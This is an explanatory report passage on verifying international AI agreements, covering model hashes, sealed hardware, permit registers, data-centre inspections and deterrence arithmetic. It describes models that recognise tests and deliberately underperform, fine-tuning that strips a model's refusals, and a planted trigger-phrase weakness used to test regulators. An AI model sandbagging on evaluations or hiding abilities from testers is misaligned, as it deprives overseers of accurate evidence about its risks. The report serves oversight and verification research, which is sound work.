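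A state could also cheat by sending a notice for every model its companies might finish, so that any launch would have a matching notice. Each notice therefore has to identify one particular model. A name isn't enough, because a company can sell a new model under an old name.

### A fingerprint of the model file

A cryptographic hash, which is a number calculated from a file's contents, can identify the model. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with that hash or to recover the file from the hash.

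A developer can submit a hash of its model with the notice without revealing the weights. At release, an inspector calculates the hash again and compares the two. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar system for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, its instructions and its software, and stores the list in a public log so that nobody can change it unnoticed. A log shared between states would likewise prevent a government from backdating a notice.

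Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Altering one weight among a trillion is enough to cause a mismatch, which doesn't show whether the developer made a trivial repair or substituted another model. Developers also compress models to run them more cheaply, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost as before.

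A matching hash can also mislead if it covers only the weights, because the developer can switch off a classifier or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing the hash. In the invented case, suppose the developer closes the bypass on day 25 by adding a new classifier. A hash of the weights would still match on day 30, although the product had changed. A single hash of the whole product would not match, but other states could not tell from it whether the developer had made the repair or swapped the model.

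It would be better to file separate hashes for the weights, the classifiers and the instructions, and to update the notice after each change. The update on day 25 would then show a new classifier and unchanged weights, so testers could retry the bypass without repeating every test of the model's abilities.

Verifying changes to the weights requires more evidence. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes signed records that link each modified model to the one it came from. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure records like these could also show that a model differs only slightly from its predecessor.

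*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for checking how a company fine-tuned a model, meaning how it trained a finished model further. AFTUNE stores hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning. An auditor can later rerun parts of the calculation on protected hardware and check whether the results agree, within a small allowance for rounding.

The size of a change to a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. After any change to the weights, testers should at least repeat the safeguard tests.

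### Models on the developer's own servers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its hash, but outsiders cannot do this for a hosted model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, point out that customers have no guarantee of which model produced an answer. A developer could submit the hash of a well-tested version and serve customers a different one.

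One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes the model inside and signs the hash with a secret key. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), this happens once at startup, and the system reuses the hash for every later answer. An inspector who has the lodged hash can check that the two match.

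*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that also links the model to its test results. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test, so neither has to show the other its secrets. The sealed environment runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score, with hashes of the model and the test. Customers who later use the model can receive proof that their answers came from the version with that score.

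The trial used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the sealed environment cost $5.80. Without it, the same work cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. A test of 10 million tokens would therefore cost $580 instead of $12, which a regulator could easily afford. But few developers would accept a 48-fold increase in the cost of serving every customer. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the increase to about fivefold.

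Other states would also have to trust the company that made the hardware. China might not trust evidence about an American model if it came from an American chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke the security features of leading companies' chips. If existing AI chips had flaws that nobody could repair, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

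Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer do not rely on the chip, but they can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Anchuri and colleagues cut this to milliseconds by checking samples of the calculation. This gives statistical evidence instead of a full proof, which may be enough for an inspector who can check many answers.

### Permits, and whether the regulator means them

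Another state would check a promise to require approval by comparing a public register of permits with the models on the market. This is easier if products display their permit numbers, as in China. If each permit also listed the model's hashes and any conditions, it would be harder for a developer to launch a new model under an old permit.

The register would show that the regulator had approved each model, but not whether it would ever refuse one. A regulator that has refused no models may be lenient, or it may be strict enough that developers fixed the problems it found or did not submit weak applications. The regulator could publish the fixes it required, the applications developers withdrew, and any letters explaining why it could not yet approve a model, like those the FDA sends about drugs.

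Published reasons would help other states check whether the regulator treats companies alike. If it refused a foreign model because of a bypass but approved a domestic one with a similar weakness, it would have to explain the difference. A regulator that always approved its leading company's models on the launch date the company had already announced would also deserve suspicion.

A second state could repeat the tests on some approved models. Suppose a regulator has approved 12 models, 3 of which it should have refused. If the second state tests 3 of the 12 at random, it has about a 62% chance of including at least one of those 3. Testing 6 raises the chance to about 91%. The regulator must not know in advance which models the second state will choose, or it could be careful only with those.

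The second state could also send the regulator a model with a harmless weakness planted in it, such as revealing a test password when given a certain phrase. This would show whether the regulator's staff can find a weakness, but not whether they would stand up to a powerful company. Medical laboratories take similar tests on samples whose contents the organizer already knows.

Peer audits, in which regulators from other countries examine the regulator, might reveal more about that. The International Atomic Energy Agency organizes such reviews of nuclear regulators. In 2007 one of its teams concluded that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety, but recommended clarifying the roles of the country's two safety bodies. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the power company. Auditors of an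 AI regulator would therefore need to follow several difficult cases from the first test result to the final decision, and interview the testers without their managers present.

### Models that never reach the market

A promise about release doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, such as those behind the attack on Hugging Face. If states extended the promise to internal use, they would need to know what was running in one another's data centres, because checking public products would no longer be enough.

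Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare their large collections of AI chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true and that the declared uses followed the rules. They would also look for undeclared work on known chips and for hidden data centres. A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

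The inspectors could use security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. They could also draw on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These methods are designed to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so they could miss a small team using a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) observes that earlier research had not established at what point such checks fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

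Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people know about them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

With 20 people, it is only about 18%. Coworkers don't make these choices independently, and a government can pick loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowers to become less useful if AI systems take over more of the research.

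Promises about secret government models are even harder to verify, because armed forces are unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine the models they use for spying or weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of serious effort. Spies might notice a powerful model that a government uses throughout its economy, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the use of such a model in AI research or cyber operations may be hard to detect.

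States could openly exclude military models from the promise. This would leave a serious gap, but covering them with a clause that nobody could check might do more harm by producing accusations with no way to settle them. Building commercial AI data centres away from military bases would at least make the centres easier to inspect without exposing military secrets.

### Models that recognize a test

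A matching hash shows that the tested model and the released one are the same file, but not that the model behaves the same way during testing and after release. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Checking that each car matched its approved design could have missed this violation.

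AI models can underperform on tests without their developers intending it. GPT-6 Astra often recognized tests and could deliberately underperform when instructed to. A government might therefore report its testers' results honestly and still mislead other states.

Researchers helped expose Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. For AI, testers could use ordinary customer accounts or examine samples of real use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a jointly trusted AI system might one day examine sensitive material and report only its conclusions, which would protect users' privacy. But these checks on real use are possible only after release. Before release, testers can make their simulations more realistic and try harder to draw out hidden abilities, but Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has none.

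If a model later proves more dangerous than its tests suggested, the agreement should require its home state to quickly correct the notice or reconsider the permit. Governments would have a reason to conceal honest mistakes if the agreement punished them as heavily as fraud.

### What is ready, and what it would cost

The simplest methods could be used soonest. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections of data centres, chip factories and chip stores as deployable now. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

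In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a way to prove that the released model is the one tested would take one to four years to develop. Baker and colleagues report that UK AISI has already run a pilot of confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy software. But a pilot between willing partners is weak evidence of security against a hostile government. MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, published a newer account of it, *Summary* (2026). It still describes minimal versions of such verification as likely to arrive soon, and warns that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. It adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

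Monitoring what happens inside data centres would take longer. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes involves installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic about the long run, but expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

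States can promise one another notice of public releases without waiting for this technology. They can already compare dates, check the hashes of open weights and repeat tests on products that anyone can buy. They need the more ambitious systems mainly to check hosted models reliably and to cover internal use.

Verification also carries risks. Inspectors might steal a model or learn how a company trained it, and a government could use monitoring equipment for surveillance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification methods could serve harmful ends and that publishing research on them could help people evade the restrictions.

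### When cheating still pays

Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery times the penalty exceeds the gain (*q* × *K* > *g* in the earlier notation). The table compares five ways to cheat, using invented numbers and a penalty of 50 units in each case.

| Cheat | Gain | Chance of discovery | Expected penalty | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: show testers a weaker model | 10 | 15% | 7.5 | More than 67 |
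| Notification: launch without notice | 5 | 95% | 47.5 | More than 5 |
| Notification: leave out a bad test result | 15 | 20% | 10 | More than 75 |
| Approval: launch openly without a permit | 60 | 95% | 47.5 | More than 63 |
| Approval: approve every model | 60 | 25% | 12.5 | More than 240 |

With these numbers, the penalty deters only a launch without notice. A government that had promised to require approval could gain 60 units either by openly ignoring the rule or by approving every model. It would approve every model, because other states would then be much less likely to prove a breach. To deter this, they would need a penalty nearly five times as large, or much better evidence of how the regulator makes decisions.

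Early discovery can also reduce the gain from cheating. Suppose the 60 units build up evenly over a year, but other states notice an unapproved hosted model and have it withdrawn after a month. The cheating state then gains only 5 units, far less than the expected penalty of 47.5. This would not work for published weights, which nobody can withdraw, or for a regulator whose leniency takes years to expose.

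Discovering a breach deters a state only if a penalty follows. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that international agreements remain hard to enforce when governments are in conflict. It suggests making a state correct a first breach under closer monitoring and suspending its certification only if the breach continues. If other states punished only half the breaches they discovered, every penalty in the last column would have to double to deter as strongly.

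False accusations weaken deterrence too, because an honest state may then suffer the penalty anyway. If *f* is the chance of wrongly punishing an honest state, the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*) × *K* > *g*.

Suppose repeat tests have a 25% chance of exposing a regulator that approves everything and a 10% chance of wrongly condemning an honest one. The penalty would have to exceed 400 units, instead of 240 if the tests never condemned honest regulators. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some chips or partial penalties would come later.

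### What another state could check

The table sets out the evidence for each promise and what would remain hidden even if states used all of it.

| Promise | What another state could observe | Likely cheat | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, with findings as advice | The testers' signed record, the hashes of the tested and released models, and a published reply to each finding | Showing testers a weaker model, giving them too little time or writing empty replies | Whether the findings influenced the decision, and whether the model hid its abilities |
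| Notice before launch | The dates of the notice and the first outside access, and whether the hashes match | Sending vague notices, omitting bad results or changing the model after giving notice | Whether the reported risks are accurate, and any use that never becomes a release |
| Permission before launch | A permit for each model on the market, the repairs and refusals, the published reasons, and the results of repeat tests and peer audits | Approving every model or reusing an old permit | Whether the regulator would refuse a valuable domestic model, and what secret government models can do |
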